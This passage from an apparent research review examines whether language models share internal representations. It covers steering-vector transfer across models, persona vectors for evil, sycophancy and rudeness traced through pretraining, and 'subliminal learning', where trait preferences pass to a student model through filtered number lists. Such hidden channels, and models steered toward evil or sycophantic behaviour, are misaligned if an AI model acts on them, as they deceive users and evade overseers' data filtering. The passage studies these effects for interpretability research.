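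CKA is also inflated when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. For two unrelated sets of $n$ random vectors in $d$ dimensions, CKA is about $1/(1+n/d)$, which is 0.95 for 201 inputs and 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but it makes moderate differences hard to interpret. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least 10 solved. Nearest-neighbor overlap gave the same order, so the difference is probably real, although the order was reversed for school mathematics. Models can therefore have similar representations of problems that most of them get wrong, which counts against treating similarity as a sign that they have found the truth.

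They also find that models agree while processing a problem (0.875) and diverge afterwards (0.274). They place the boundary at the first layer where a probe can predict whether the model will answer correctly. But they report 0.917 for deep layers in general, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, so the size of the drop may depend on how they divided the layers.

Overlapping training data and tasks may also explain agreement between models more simply than a shared reality does. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Li, Hung Anh Vu and colleagues for the finding that such overlap makes representations more similar. They also cite a 2025 proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe that two deep linear networks can have similar representations without having similar functions, and vice versa. Similarity scores therefore cannot replace experiments that change a model's internal states and observe its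 output.

### Steering an image model with a word's vector

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, ran such experiments on language and vision models. They wanted to know whether models agree on how a change in their internal state alters their output. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a matrix $J_\ell$ that describes how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changes the final state, averaged over many contexts. If $u_t$ is the output vector of word $t$, then

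$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the model's score for that word. Lee and colleagues, who fitted their map on output vectors alone, in effect assumed that $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

Murphy and Brostow first compared how 23 base language models from five families arrange the vectors of 1,456 words. They used a version of CKA that corrects for the inflation and averages 0 for unrelated data. Agreement between families was 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.64 for output vectors alone and 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Agreement rose with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then leveled off, which gives only limited support to the hypothesis's claim about scale.

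They then fitted a rotation between two models on one set of words, used it to carry the vectors of other words, and steered the receiving model with them. Their receiving models were:

- language models from another family;
- Qwen3-VL, a language model that also takes images as input;
- SDXL, an image generator;
- image classifiers that learned 1,000 numbered categories and never saw any text.

The table compares the rotation with a ridge map, the receiving model's own vector, and a rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs. All tests use words or categories held out from fitting the map.

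| Receiving model and measure | Rotation | Ridge map | Own vector | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model: correlation of side effects with those of its own vector | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1 | 0 or below |
| Qwen3-VL: names the new object in the steered half of a picture | 92% | – | 100% | 0% |
| SDXL: draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% | at most 0.2% |
| Image classifier, steered from a language model: rise in the category's log-odds | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 | 0.06 |
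| Language model, steered from an image classifier: rise in the word's log-odds | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 | −0.01 |

The side effects in the first row are changes in the scores of about 2,500 other words. For example, pushing a model toward "dog" should also raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". The carried vectors had much the same pattern of side effects as the native ones.

In the Qwen3-VL test, Murphy and Brostow placed two photos of dogs side by side and added the transferred vector for "elephant" minus the one for "dog" to the image tokens of one half. The model reported an elephant in that half only. Part of the effect is a general bias toward the new word, since the same kind of vector made the model name the new object 26 percent of the time on plain gray images.

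The image classifiers are the strongest test of the hypothesis because they share no text with the language models. Steering worked in both directions for all 437 pairs, but the transferred vectors achieved only 20 to 23 percent of the native vectors' effect. About two thirds of the effect was also common to closely related categories, so the models' representations agree more on general kinds than on specific categories. Murphy and Brostow found no such agreement for vision models trained without labels, with only a simple classifier added afterwards, although these models' activations did resemble those of language models.

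Nothing in the training of separate models requires that a rotation alone be enough to align them. Transformers normalize the length of the residual stream before each block reads it, so stretching some axes more than others would change what the model computes. This fixes the angles between directions within one model but does not make them the same in another. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the Platonic hypothesis explains why the angles match across models, but they leave testing this to future work.

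### Carrying a probe and carrying a push

Murphy and Brostow's experiments concern steering, where the forward map carries a direction $v$ as $Mv$. A probe $w$ is a scoring rule, and the aim is to find a rule that gives the same score to the corresponding state in model B. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fit a second map, $N$, from B back to A, so that $h_A \approx N h_B + b'$. Substituting this into the probe's score gives

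$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (N h_B + b') = (N^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top b'.$$

The carried probe is $N^\top w$, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the original probe. The last term adds the same amount to every score, so it does not affect their ranking.

Suppose that model B stores model A's state $(x, y)$ as $(x, 2y)$, and that the probe in A is (1, 1), which gives the score $x + y$. The forward map, from A to B, would turn the probe into (1, 2), which scores B's state as $x + 4y$. The transposed reverse map turns it into (1, 0.5), which gives the correct score, $x + y$. A steering direction of (1, 1) needs the forward map instead, which turns it into (1, 2), because raising $y$ by 1 in A corresponds to raising the second number by 2 in B. The two rules agree when the map is a rotation.

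Using the right rule for each, Sadeghi and Becker found that probes transferred better than steering directions in 11 of 12 comparisons. Before the experiments, they defined strong transfer as a carried direction keeping at least 80 percent of native performance, and weak transfer as keeping less than 50 percent. By these criteria, nine comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because the carried direction kept between 50 and 80 percent of native steering performance. One comparison showed strong transfer for probing only. The other two, both for sentiment directions carried into Qwen, showed strong transfer for probing and steering.

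Probes also appear to transfer better than they do because their scores are ranking probabilities, as in Kim and Han's tests, and cannot exceed 1. If the native probe scores 0.97 and the carried one 0.90, the carried probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85 percent, of the above-chance part. If we instead measure how many standard deviations separate the two groups of answers, the values are about 2.66 and 1.81, so the carried probe keeps 68 percent. On this second scale, Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes kept 65 to 79 percent instead of 81 to 91, but they still kept more than steering did in 9 of 12 comparisons.

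Models probably agree more on the directions that detect a concept than on the directions that steer toward it. The best probe gives little weight to directions along which texts of the same class vary a lot. Suppose true and false answers differ by 1 on average along each of two axes, but the variance within each class is 1 along the first axis and 100 along the second. The best probe is then (1, 0.01), while the difference of means, used for steering, is (1, 1). A map between two models that gets the second axis wrong would barely affect the probe but would distort much of the steering direction. Models also process similar text, so they are likely to represent it similarly, while the effect of adding a steering direction depends on each model's later layers.

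Murphy and Brostow found that, for words, models also agree on the directions that affect output. This is less surprising than it would be for a trait. Every language model has an output vector for "elephant" and learns, by predicting text, which other words occur in similar contexts. Traits such as preferring true answers or admitting ignorance don't correspond to any single word.

Models can also share information that has little effect on their answers. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict, from one model's states, whether that model would answer a problem correctly, and tested them on other models. The probes were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. They then removed the part of the state that predicted correctness. This changed only 1.5 percent of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5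 percent on the 224 that at least ten had solved. They conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. A three-point advantage shows little shared information, and their description of the method does not mention a map between models, which models of different widths would need. The low rate of changed answers is also unsurprising, since a model could represent that it is likely to be right without using that signal to choose its answer.

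### What convergence predicts for traits

The hypothesis is about how models represent the world, and the world that text describes includes flatterers and liars. If the hypothesis is right, large models should represent flattery in similar ways, and probes for it should transfer between them, but that doesn't mean the models flatter equally often. The closest Huh and colleagues come to predicting dispositions is to say that larger models should hallucinate less and should reflect the biases in their training data without exaggerating them.

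If models converge on the same representations, a map between them fitted on text unrelated to a trait should still be able to transfer the trait's steering direction with nearly the strength of the target model's own, provided the text covers that direction. Transfer should also be better between larger models.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares how models represent emotions, which are closer to traits than words or objects are. It covers twelve models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the base and instruction-tuned versions from six model series. Jeong ran each model on short passages describing 21 emotional states, averaged its activations for each emotion, and subtracted the overall mean. The cosine similarity between two of the resulting vectors measures how similarly a model represents those two emotions. Jeong calculated this for all 210 pairs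 of emotions in each model, then computed the rank correlation of these values between models.

For five of the six series, the correlations between models' emotion geometries were 0.74 to 0.92, with the highest between two generations of Llama. Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model also correlated at 0.92 or more. The sixth series, Gemma-3 1B, correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model because its base model's activations nearly all point the same way. Jeong treats this figure as unreliable, not as evidence that the model represents emotions differently. Linearly rescaling the similarities doesn't help because it leaves the correlation unchanged.

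Jeong's other checks show how much such comparisons depend on the procedure. Vectors from passages that a model read correlated with vectors from stories that the same model wrote at 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Storing the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 also changed the story vectors. The 8-bit and 16-bit versions correlated at only 0.22 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, although the rest of the procedure was the same. Vectors obtained from one model in two ways can therefore correlate less than vectors obtained in the same way from two developers' models. Some of the high agreement between models may come from the passages, which were the same for every model.

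The emotion vectors describe how models interpret emotions in other people's stories, so they are evidence about the models' concepts more than their dispositions. The emotion geometries of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B correlated at 0.81, but the two models behaved differently on a separate test. Qwen gave way easily on questions of knowledge but followed procedures inconsistently, and Llama did the opposite. Jeong infers that the behavioral differences arise downstream of the shared representation. Since the study compared emotions and not sycophancy, the two models could still represent deference to a user quite differently.

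Among these studies, only Murphy and Brostow steered models with directions for lasting dispositions. In a supplementary test, they extracted seven persona vectors from instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred the same kind of trait direction from Llama to Qwen. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on the models' activations for 6,000 isolated words, excluding words related to the traits, and used it to transfer the vectors between all 12 ordered pairs of models. The transferred vectors moved every trait they could test in the right direction, with an average of 57 percent of the effect of the target model's own vectors (95 percent interval 38 to 78).

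That figure is close to the 54 percent for refusal that Armstrong and colleagues obtained with a map fitted on ordinary questions, and to the 58 percent for truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. The three studies measure effects differently, so the match may be a coincidence. All three results are consistent with partial convergence, but also with full convergence and imperfect maps, because a map fitted on text unrelated to a trait may not capture the trait's direction well.

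The persona test is a short supplement to a paper about words and images, and Murphy and Brostow report no results for control directions in it. The four models are too close in size to test whether larger models agree more. They are also all assistants, so similar post-training could explain their agreement, as it could for Huang and colleagues' chat models.

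## Trait directions before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it helps show whether the traits assistants share come from pretraining or from similar post-training. A direction that already works in the base model cannot have come from post-training, and experimenters can apply it to the assistant without a map between the two models' activation spaces.

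Panickssery and colleagues made this comparison early, in a small part of their 2023 paper. They built vectors from both Llama 2 7B Chat and the 7B base model to test whether the two models' directions were similar and whether the base model's vectors transferred. Their paired questions suit base models because the model only has to read the texts, without following instructions or showing the trait itself.

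This convenience limits what a base model's direction can represent. One of their corrigibility questions asks the model to consent to a change that would make it use more slang. A base model has no assistant role that would lead it to agree or object, so its direction presumably captures the difference between text in which someone consents and text in which someone refuses.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

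In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built trait directions from text that the base model itself wrote, and looked for when in pretraining this becomes possible. They used OLMo-3 7B and Apertus 8B, whose developers have released many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during pretraining). They studied four traits: evil (intending to harm people), sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

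Base models continue text and do not reliably follow a request to behave in a certain way, so the team used stories about a man called Alex. For each trait and checkpoint, they proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the model a description of Alex as having the trait or its opposite, then the start of a sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet", and let the model continue.
2. GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence. They kept only continuations that passed a threshold of 50 on both.
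3. They took the difference of means between the two sets of continuations, using activations averaged over the generated tokens.

The result is a persona vector, the kind of direction Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred from Llama to Qwen. When steering OLMo-3, the team scaled the added vector to 0.3 to 0.75 times the length of the steered model's typical activation. They measured the effect as the rise in the average trait score on 20 other prompts that did not ask for the trait.

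After 4.2 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo-3 did not write coherently enough to yield any trait vectors. After 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of its pretraining, it yielded vectors for evil, sycophantic and impolite. Steering the same checkpoint with these vectors raised its scores by 9.7 points for evil, 12.1 for sycophantic and 16.9 for impolite. The first humorous vector came at 21 billion tokens and had no reliable effect. At the end of pretraining, the humorous vector added only 5.3 points. The method cannot find a direction until the model can write about the trait, so the directions may form earlier than these results show.

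Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the trait vectors with two controls at five of the OLMo-3 checkpoints. The first was a random direction of the same length, and the second was a vector recomputed after randomly reassigning the same continuations to the two sides. The shuffled vector is the harder test because it lies among the directions along which the model's writing varies. Both controls had effects near zero, and the real vectors had three to ten times their effect. The directions are therefore specific within each checkpoint.

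### How well early vectors steer the finished chat model

The same study then applied the vectors from pretraining checkpoints to OLMo-3 7B Instruct, the finished chat model. The table shows the rise in trait score in points out of 100. The recovery figures are for the vector from the final base model.

| Persona | Vector from first usable checkpoint | Vector from final base model | Chat model's own vector | Recovery |
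|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.1 | 11.3 | 19.4 | 58% |
| Sycophantic | 4.7 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 35% |
| Impolite | 0.8 | 9.6 | 20.6 | 47% |
| Humorous | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 13% |

For three of the four traits, the paper's results do not support its summary's claim that vectors formed within 0.22 percent of pretraining remain effective in the finished chat models. The earliest evil vector raised the chat model's score by 0.09 points, too little to notice in the answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues mark that rise as statistically significant, which is possible if the unsteered model almost always scores zero. Impolite vectors had no reliable effect on the chat model until 2.97 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining. Only the sycophantic vector had a noticeable effect from the start, about a quarter of the native vector's.

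Vectors from the end of pretraining did much better. A direction found in a model with no assistant training moved the assistant about half as far toward evil or rudeness as the assistant's own direction did. For sycophancy, the trait that most concerns how an assistant treats its user, it moved the assistant only about a third as far.

The missing share has at least two possible causes. Post-training may have changed the direction, or the two vectors may differ because they come from different kinds of text. The base model's vector comes from third-person descriptions of Alex, while the usual method for chat models instructs the model itself to behave badly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues partly tested the second cause by also extracting evil vectors from short dialogues and from stories. The three vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each one steered the final base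 model on all three kinds of text. The story vector even raised the evil score in dialogues more than the dialogue vector did (25.5 points against 18.8). So, at least for evil, a change of format doesn't have to weaken steering much.

The team ran the random and shuffled controls only when steering a checkpoint with its own vector, so the transfer results have no controls. Since random directions did not make the base models sound evil, they probably wouldn't add 11 points in the chat model either. They might, however, account for effects of one or two points.

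The results are also noisy. In one list of Apertus results, steering the final base model with its own sycophantic vector gives a rise of 11.6 points. In another, the rise is 26.3 points for what appears to be the same vector, model, layer and strength. Vectors from neighboring Apertus checkpoints, at 1.7 and 2.1 trillion tokens, raised the chat model's sycophancy by 30.5 and 0.2 points. Differences of ten points between single entries therefore mean little, and the trend over many checkpoints is more reliable.

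The earliest available Apertus checkpoint is at 210 billion tokens, 1.4 percent of pretraining. Vectors from this checkpoint raised the finished chat model's scores by 2.6 points for evil, 3.5 for sycophantic and 9.4 for impolite, though the sycophantic increase was not reliable. Vectors from the final base model raised the scores by 4.5 points for evil, 29.8 for sycophantic and 28.7 for impolite. The final base model's sycophantic vector worked far better than the one from OLMo-3, but its evil vector worked worse. We cannot calculate recovery for Apertus without figures for the chat model's own vectors.

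### What each stage of post-training changes

OLMo-3's developers post-trained it in three stages and released the model after each. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example answers. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it to prefer the better of two answers. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered all three versions with the vectors from the final base model.

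| Persona | After SFT | After DPO | Finished chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Sycophantic | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Impolite | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Humorous | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

DPO roughly halved the effect for three of the traits, and the last stage changed little except for humor. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts its strength is too strong, because recovery is between 13 and 58 percent. If post-training only made the model respond less to the same direction, the base model's vector and the chat model's own vector would weaken together, and recovery would stay near 100 percent.

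The impolite vector is an exception. After SFT, the model's own impolite vector raised its score by only 2.5 points, which was not reliable, while the base model's vector raised it by 20.0. SFT teaches polite answers, so the model may have produced too little rude text to give a good vector. The two tests used different layers and strengths, so the comparison is rough, but the weakness of a model's own vector may reflect how researchers extracted it more than what the model represents.

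### The main axis of persona space

Four traits are a small sample of what a model can imitate. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked each of three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. After a judge model removed the answers that did not fit the role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over the remaining answers to get one vector per role. They then used principal component analysis to find the axes along which the role vectors vary most.

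In every model, the first axis ran from roles such as evaluator and consultant to characters such as bard and ghost. The model's ordinary answers, given without any role, fell almost at the evaluator end of this axis but nearer the middle of the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore define an Assistant Axis as the mean activation on ordinary answers minus the mean over all fully played roles. Steering toward it reinforced helpful and harmless behavior. Steering away from it made the models more willing to take on another identity and, at high strength, often led them to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

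To compare models of different widths without a map between them, they calculated the cosine similarity between each role's vector and a given axis in each model, then correlated the resulting lists across models. This resembles Kim and Han's anchors, with roles in place of prompts. For the first axis, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. On the second axis, Qwen and Llama still correlated at 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with them was below 0.61. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.56, and Gemma's axis was nearly unrelated to either.

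The assistant sits at one extreme of the shared axis, so similar post-training could again explain the agreement, unless base models also have the axis. Lu and colleagues tested whether base models have it in two ways.

In one test, they ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the answers that the chat version had written, and the same analysis produced nearly identical axes. They infer that the axes probably come from pretraining. But the base model only read these answers, and a consultant's prose differs from a ghost's in vocabulary and tone, which any good language model should represent. The result shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in much the same way as the chat model, but not that it is inclined to play any of them. The test also covered only one family, so it does not show that the base versions of Qwen and Llama agree with each other.

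Lu and colleagues also ran a causal test, applying the axis to base models. It mainly promoted helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, and inhibited spiritual ones. A base model has no trained assistant identity, so the axis must act on something the model learned from ordinary text, perhaps the voice of a professional giving advice.

This fits a view that Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe as increasingly common, in which post-training and system prompts shape one character, a helpful assistant, and the model by default predicts what that character would do. The components that characters are built from would then exist before the assistant does. But the view does not specify how much post-training adds when it combines them, and the low recovery for sycophancy in OLMo-3 suggests that it adds something.

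### How far one model's persona effects predict another's

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured the contributions of ancestry and post-training from behavior alone, without steering. They told a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone with a high or low tolerance for risk, and gave it a choice between options A and B. For each question they computed the log odds

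$$z = \log p(A) - \log p(B).$$

The persona effect is the change in $z$ when one attribute changes and the rest of the prompt stays the same. It was measured for 57 attributes in the base and post-trained versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Tülu 3.

Their score for a prediction $\hat y$ of the true effects $y$ is

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum y^2},$$

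with weights that balance the types of question and attribute. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction that no persona has any effect. Suppose that a higher risk tolerance changes a chat model's log odds by 2, −1 and 1 on three questions, and its base model's by 1, −1 and 1. The best single multiplier for the base model's effects is 4/3, which predicts 1.33, −1.33 and 1.33. The squared errors add up to 0.67 and the squared effects to 6, so $Q^2$ is about 0.89. (In the study, Zhou and colleagues fitted the multiplier on 181 questions and tested it on 45 new ones.)

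Predicting a target's effects by multiplying those of its own base model by one number gave a $Q^2$ of 0.62 to 0.79, depending on the model. Using another model's effects directly gave a median of 0.47. The target's own base model thus predicts its reactions better than another developer's assistant does, although only the assistant has been through post-training. For this kind of behavior, a shared pretraining run matters more than a shared goal in post-training.

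The 0.47 is still well above zero. Part of it probably comes from the questions, since any competent model will guess that a risk-tolerant person takes the riskier option. Such agreement reflects the model's knowledge of people rather than its own dispositions.

Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 share a base model but had different post-training, so comparing them tests whether the base model determines how post-training changes a model. Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate multiplier, or gain, for each combination of attribute and question type, then used one model's gains to predict how post-training had changed the other. In both directions, the borrowed gains were not significantly better than a single multiplier for all attributes. They did better than the same gains shuffled among attributes, so the two models' changes had something in common, but too little to be useful for prediction.

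The result was the same for the other models. Gains borrowed from another model, with only their overall size adjusted to the target, did worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 ordered pairs, significantly so in 29. Most of the pattern comes from the base model, and what training adds differs from model to model.

The stages of training also differ in that DPO mostly scales persona effects by a common factor, while SFT changes their pattern. In the three models with separate SFT and DPO versions, a single multiplier removed 69 to 78 percent of the error of assuming that DPO changed nothing, but only 3 to 37 percent of the equivalent error for SFT. In OLMo-3, SFT strengthened most persona effects but weakened those of gender in all three types of question. The DPO result agrees with the near-uniform halving that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found for three of the four persona vectors in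 OLMo-3.

### Number lists that pass on a trait

Models with a common ancestor also share a similarity that trait scores and persona prompts don't detect, and it can let one model pass a trait to another through unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning. In their example, a teacher model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers. The student, a copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists, then also prefers owls, although the lists never mention them. The effect appears mainly when the teacher and student start from the same weights.

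In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain subliminal learning with steering directions. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which generated lists of numbers under a system prompt telling it to love cats. They removed lists with any apparent link to cats, such as a 9 for a cat's nine lives, and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student named "cat" as its favorite animal 67.7 percent of the time on average, up from 2.0 percent before fine-tuning.

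They computed two vectors. The teacher vector is the average change in the residual stream when the cat prompt replaces a neutral one. The student vector is the average change that fine-tuning causes, with a neutral prompt both before and after. During training, the change in the student's activations came to point more and more in the direction of the teacher vector. In a student trained on lists from an unprompted model, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1. Four interventions tested whether the vectors cause the effect:

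- Steering the original model with the student vector made it favor cats without any fine-tuning.
- Resetting the student's component along its vector to the original model's value removed over half of the preference.
- Removing the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its lists left them almost unable to pass on the preference.
- Steering the original model with the teacher vector, without a cat prompt, produced lists that did pass it on.

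The explanation is that a steering vector has more than one effect. The vector for cats makes a model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes the probabilities of everything else, including which number comes next. Filtering removes mentions of cats but leaves the changed numbers. A student model can learn to predict those numbers by shifting its activations along the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

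Suppose adding the cat vector makes 7 slightly more common in model A's lists but makes 3 more common in model B's. Lists from a cat-loving A then contain too many 7s. A copy of A can reproduce them by moving along its cat vector. Model B has to raise the probability of 7 in some other way, because its cat vector favors 3. A good map could probably match the two models' cat directions, but those directions would still have different accidental effects on numbers.

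The measurements agree with this account. Adding the teacher vector to the original model reduced its average prediction loss on the teacher's lists from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the improvement from the full cat prompt. How well a vector steered the original model also predicted whether the student would acquire the preference. Of 16 animals in Qwen, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had vectors that never made the original model name the animal, and the student did not acquire a preference for any of them. Peacocks were a partial exception, since their vector steered well but the student acquired the preference only after longer training.

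### Ten traits, two families and two variants

To find out why the effect stops at the border between models, Blank and colleagues extracted vectors for four animal preferences and six emotions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They steered each model with its own vector and measured how much this helped it to predict text that either model had written under the trait:

$$\text{relative loss reduction} = \frac{L_0 - L_v}{L_0},$$

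where $L_0$ is the loss per token without steering and $L_v$ the loss with it. In the cat example above, this is $(0.727-0.682)/0.727$, or about 6 percent. They scored filtered number lists and ordinary text separately.

Each model's vectors reliably reduced that model's loss on its own output. The benefit was weaker across the two families, and OLMo's vectors increased the loss on Qwen's number lists, as the account predicts. They also had no effect on the loss on Qwen's ordinary text, which the account doesn't predict. If both models represent happiness, pushing OLMo toward happiness should help it predict happy text from any author. Perhaps Qwen and OLMo express the same trait in different styles, or the steering strength suited one model's output better than the other's.

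OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version that reasons at length before answering, descend from the same base model. For the same ten traits, each version's vectors reduced the loss on its own output and on the other's, for both number lists and ordinary text. Steering the Instruct version lowered its loss on its own ordinary text by 61 percent and on the Think version's by 57 percent. The reduction was smaller on the other version's number lists. Different post-training thus left many of the vectors' accidental effects in place. Blank and colleagues did not fine-tune one version on the other's lists, so this test shows that the condition for subliminal learning holds between variants, but it does not show the learning itself.

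Qwen students fine-tuned on OLMo's lists, and OLMo students fine-tuned on Qwen's, showed no clear gain in their preference for cats, dogs or tigers. Being from the same family as the teacher did not guarantee transfer. The table shows how often students of different sizes named cats after training on lists from the 7B Qwen2.5 teacher.

| Qwen2.5 student | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
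|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1.5B | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| 3B | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| 7B (same weights as the teacher) | 2.0 | 67.7 |
| 14B | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Refusal directions transfer between model sizes and families once a suitable map connects the models. Subliminal learning uses no such map. It also depends on how a direction affects unrelated text, and there is no reason to expect separately trained models to share those effects. It is therefore a much stricter test than steering of whether two models are related.

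Developers sometimes train models on text from other developers' models, which might spread traits between families unnoticed and make unrelated models look alike. These results make such hidden transfer unlikely, but visible examples of a trait, such as flattering answers in the training data, could still teach it to any model.

Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors explain most but not all of the effect, and that Gemma-3 4B learned much less than Qwen. Preferences transferred only when training adjusted a small set of added weights with an optimizer such as Adam, which scales each weight's updates separately. Fine-tuning all the weights on a prompted teacher's lists did not transfer them.

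## Does transfer show that values come from language modeling?

Hidden traits pass through number lists only between models with the same starting weights, but steering directions also work between models that developers trained separately. That suggests an argument about where a model's values come from:

1. Trait directions carry over between separately trained models.
2. What carries over is a value disposition, such as a tendency to deceive or to flatter.
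3. The models have nothing relevant in common except that they learned to predict human text.

Therefore the dispositions come from language modeling, and not from a particular developer's alignment training.

Doctors reason the same way when they trace an outbreak to the one meal that all the patients ate. The inference holds only if the patients have the same illness and had no other exposure in common.

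### What an equal effect can prove

With maps fitted on unrelated text, carried directions for refusal and persona traits had a little over half the effect of native directions, so something does carry over. But the argument that values come from language modeling also requires the carried direction to represent the same thing in both models.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering experiments cannot establish this. For a small push, the later layers respond almost linearly, so adding $\alpha v$ changes the scores for the next token by about $\alpha J v$. The matrix $J$ records how strongly each number in the residual stream affects each score. If the later layers ignore some direction $v_0$, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

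$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

and $v + v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does. Suppose the stream has two numbers and the later layers read only the first. The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is −0.8. A steering direction is therefore non-identifiable, meaning that no experiment that looks only at outputs can single it out from the others with the same effect.

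The proof requires a direction that has no effect on the later layers for any prompt. Since $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another, and the equivalence is probably only approximate in a real model.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with five traits such as politeness and truthfulness. For each trait they computed one vector as a difference of means and another as a first principal component. The two vectors' cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet automatic classifiers gave the steered texts similar scores, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. This comparison doesn't measure how large either effect was, so two vectors that hardly changed the text would also score alike. That may be what happened with sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54.

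The vectors were not equivalent in every respect. Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random perpendicular vector of the same length to each steering vector. This addition changed the next-token scores 85 to 105 percent as much as the steering vector itself had in Qwen, and 54 to 84 percent as much in Llama, so it clearly affected the later layers.

They point out that swapping the steering vector for a random one changed the scores even more. But a swap also removes the steering vector's own effect. If the two effects are equal in size and unrelated, the ratio between the addition and the swap should be $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, by the Pythagorean theorem. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. The experiments support the claim that vectors with different overall effects can score alike on one trait.

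Even this weaker result limits what the transfer studies can show. Sadeghi and Becker had already shown with sentiment directions in Gemma that a transferred direction can work at a cosine similarity near zero. More importantly, even 100 percent recovery does not show that two models represent a trait in the same way.

A defender of the argument can reply that researchers fit the best maps without trait labels from the target model, and that random directions put through such a map do almost nothing. A mapped trait direction would then be very unlikely to match any of the effective vectors unless the two models' states corresponded. That seems right, and it saves a modest version of the first premise, that the models' states correspond well enough for a direction from one to produce the trait in the other.

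### An axis and a position on it

Many trait directions mark what a text is about rather than how the model is inclined to act. The usual refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and Kim and Han's probes may have recognized genres. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion in base models as well as in their instruction-tuned versions, and treats this as evidence that pretraining installs emotional representations. A model has to recognize anger in a story to predict the next line, but recognizing anger does not make the model prone to it.

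The best reply is that some directions do change behavior. Persona vectors raised trait scores on prompts that did not ask for the trait. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment on GPT-4o in which harmful fine-tuning strengthened a feature that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Amplifying the feature made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. A feature that represents a kind of speaker can evidently act as a disposition when the model itself is speaking. The reply is convincing for persona vectors but less so for refusal.

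The word "disposition" is still ambiguous. It could mean that a model's internal states include an axis from honest to deceitful, and that pushing them along it changes what the model says. It could also mean that the states are near the deceitful end without any push. A disposition in the first sense doesn't show that the model has one in the second, just as a novelist's ability to write a convincing liar doesn't show that the novelist lies.

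Transfer experiments compare only the axis along which a trait varies, not where each model sits on that axis by default. Neither of the two means that define a steering direction comes from the model's usual state, and the recovery score subtracts the unsteered behavior. Suppose model A lies in 2 percent of its answers and model B in 40 percent. If A's direction and B's own direction each raise B's rate to 70 percent, recovery is 100 percent, even though B lies twenty times as often as A by default.

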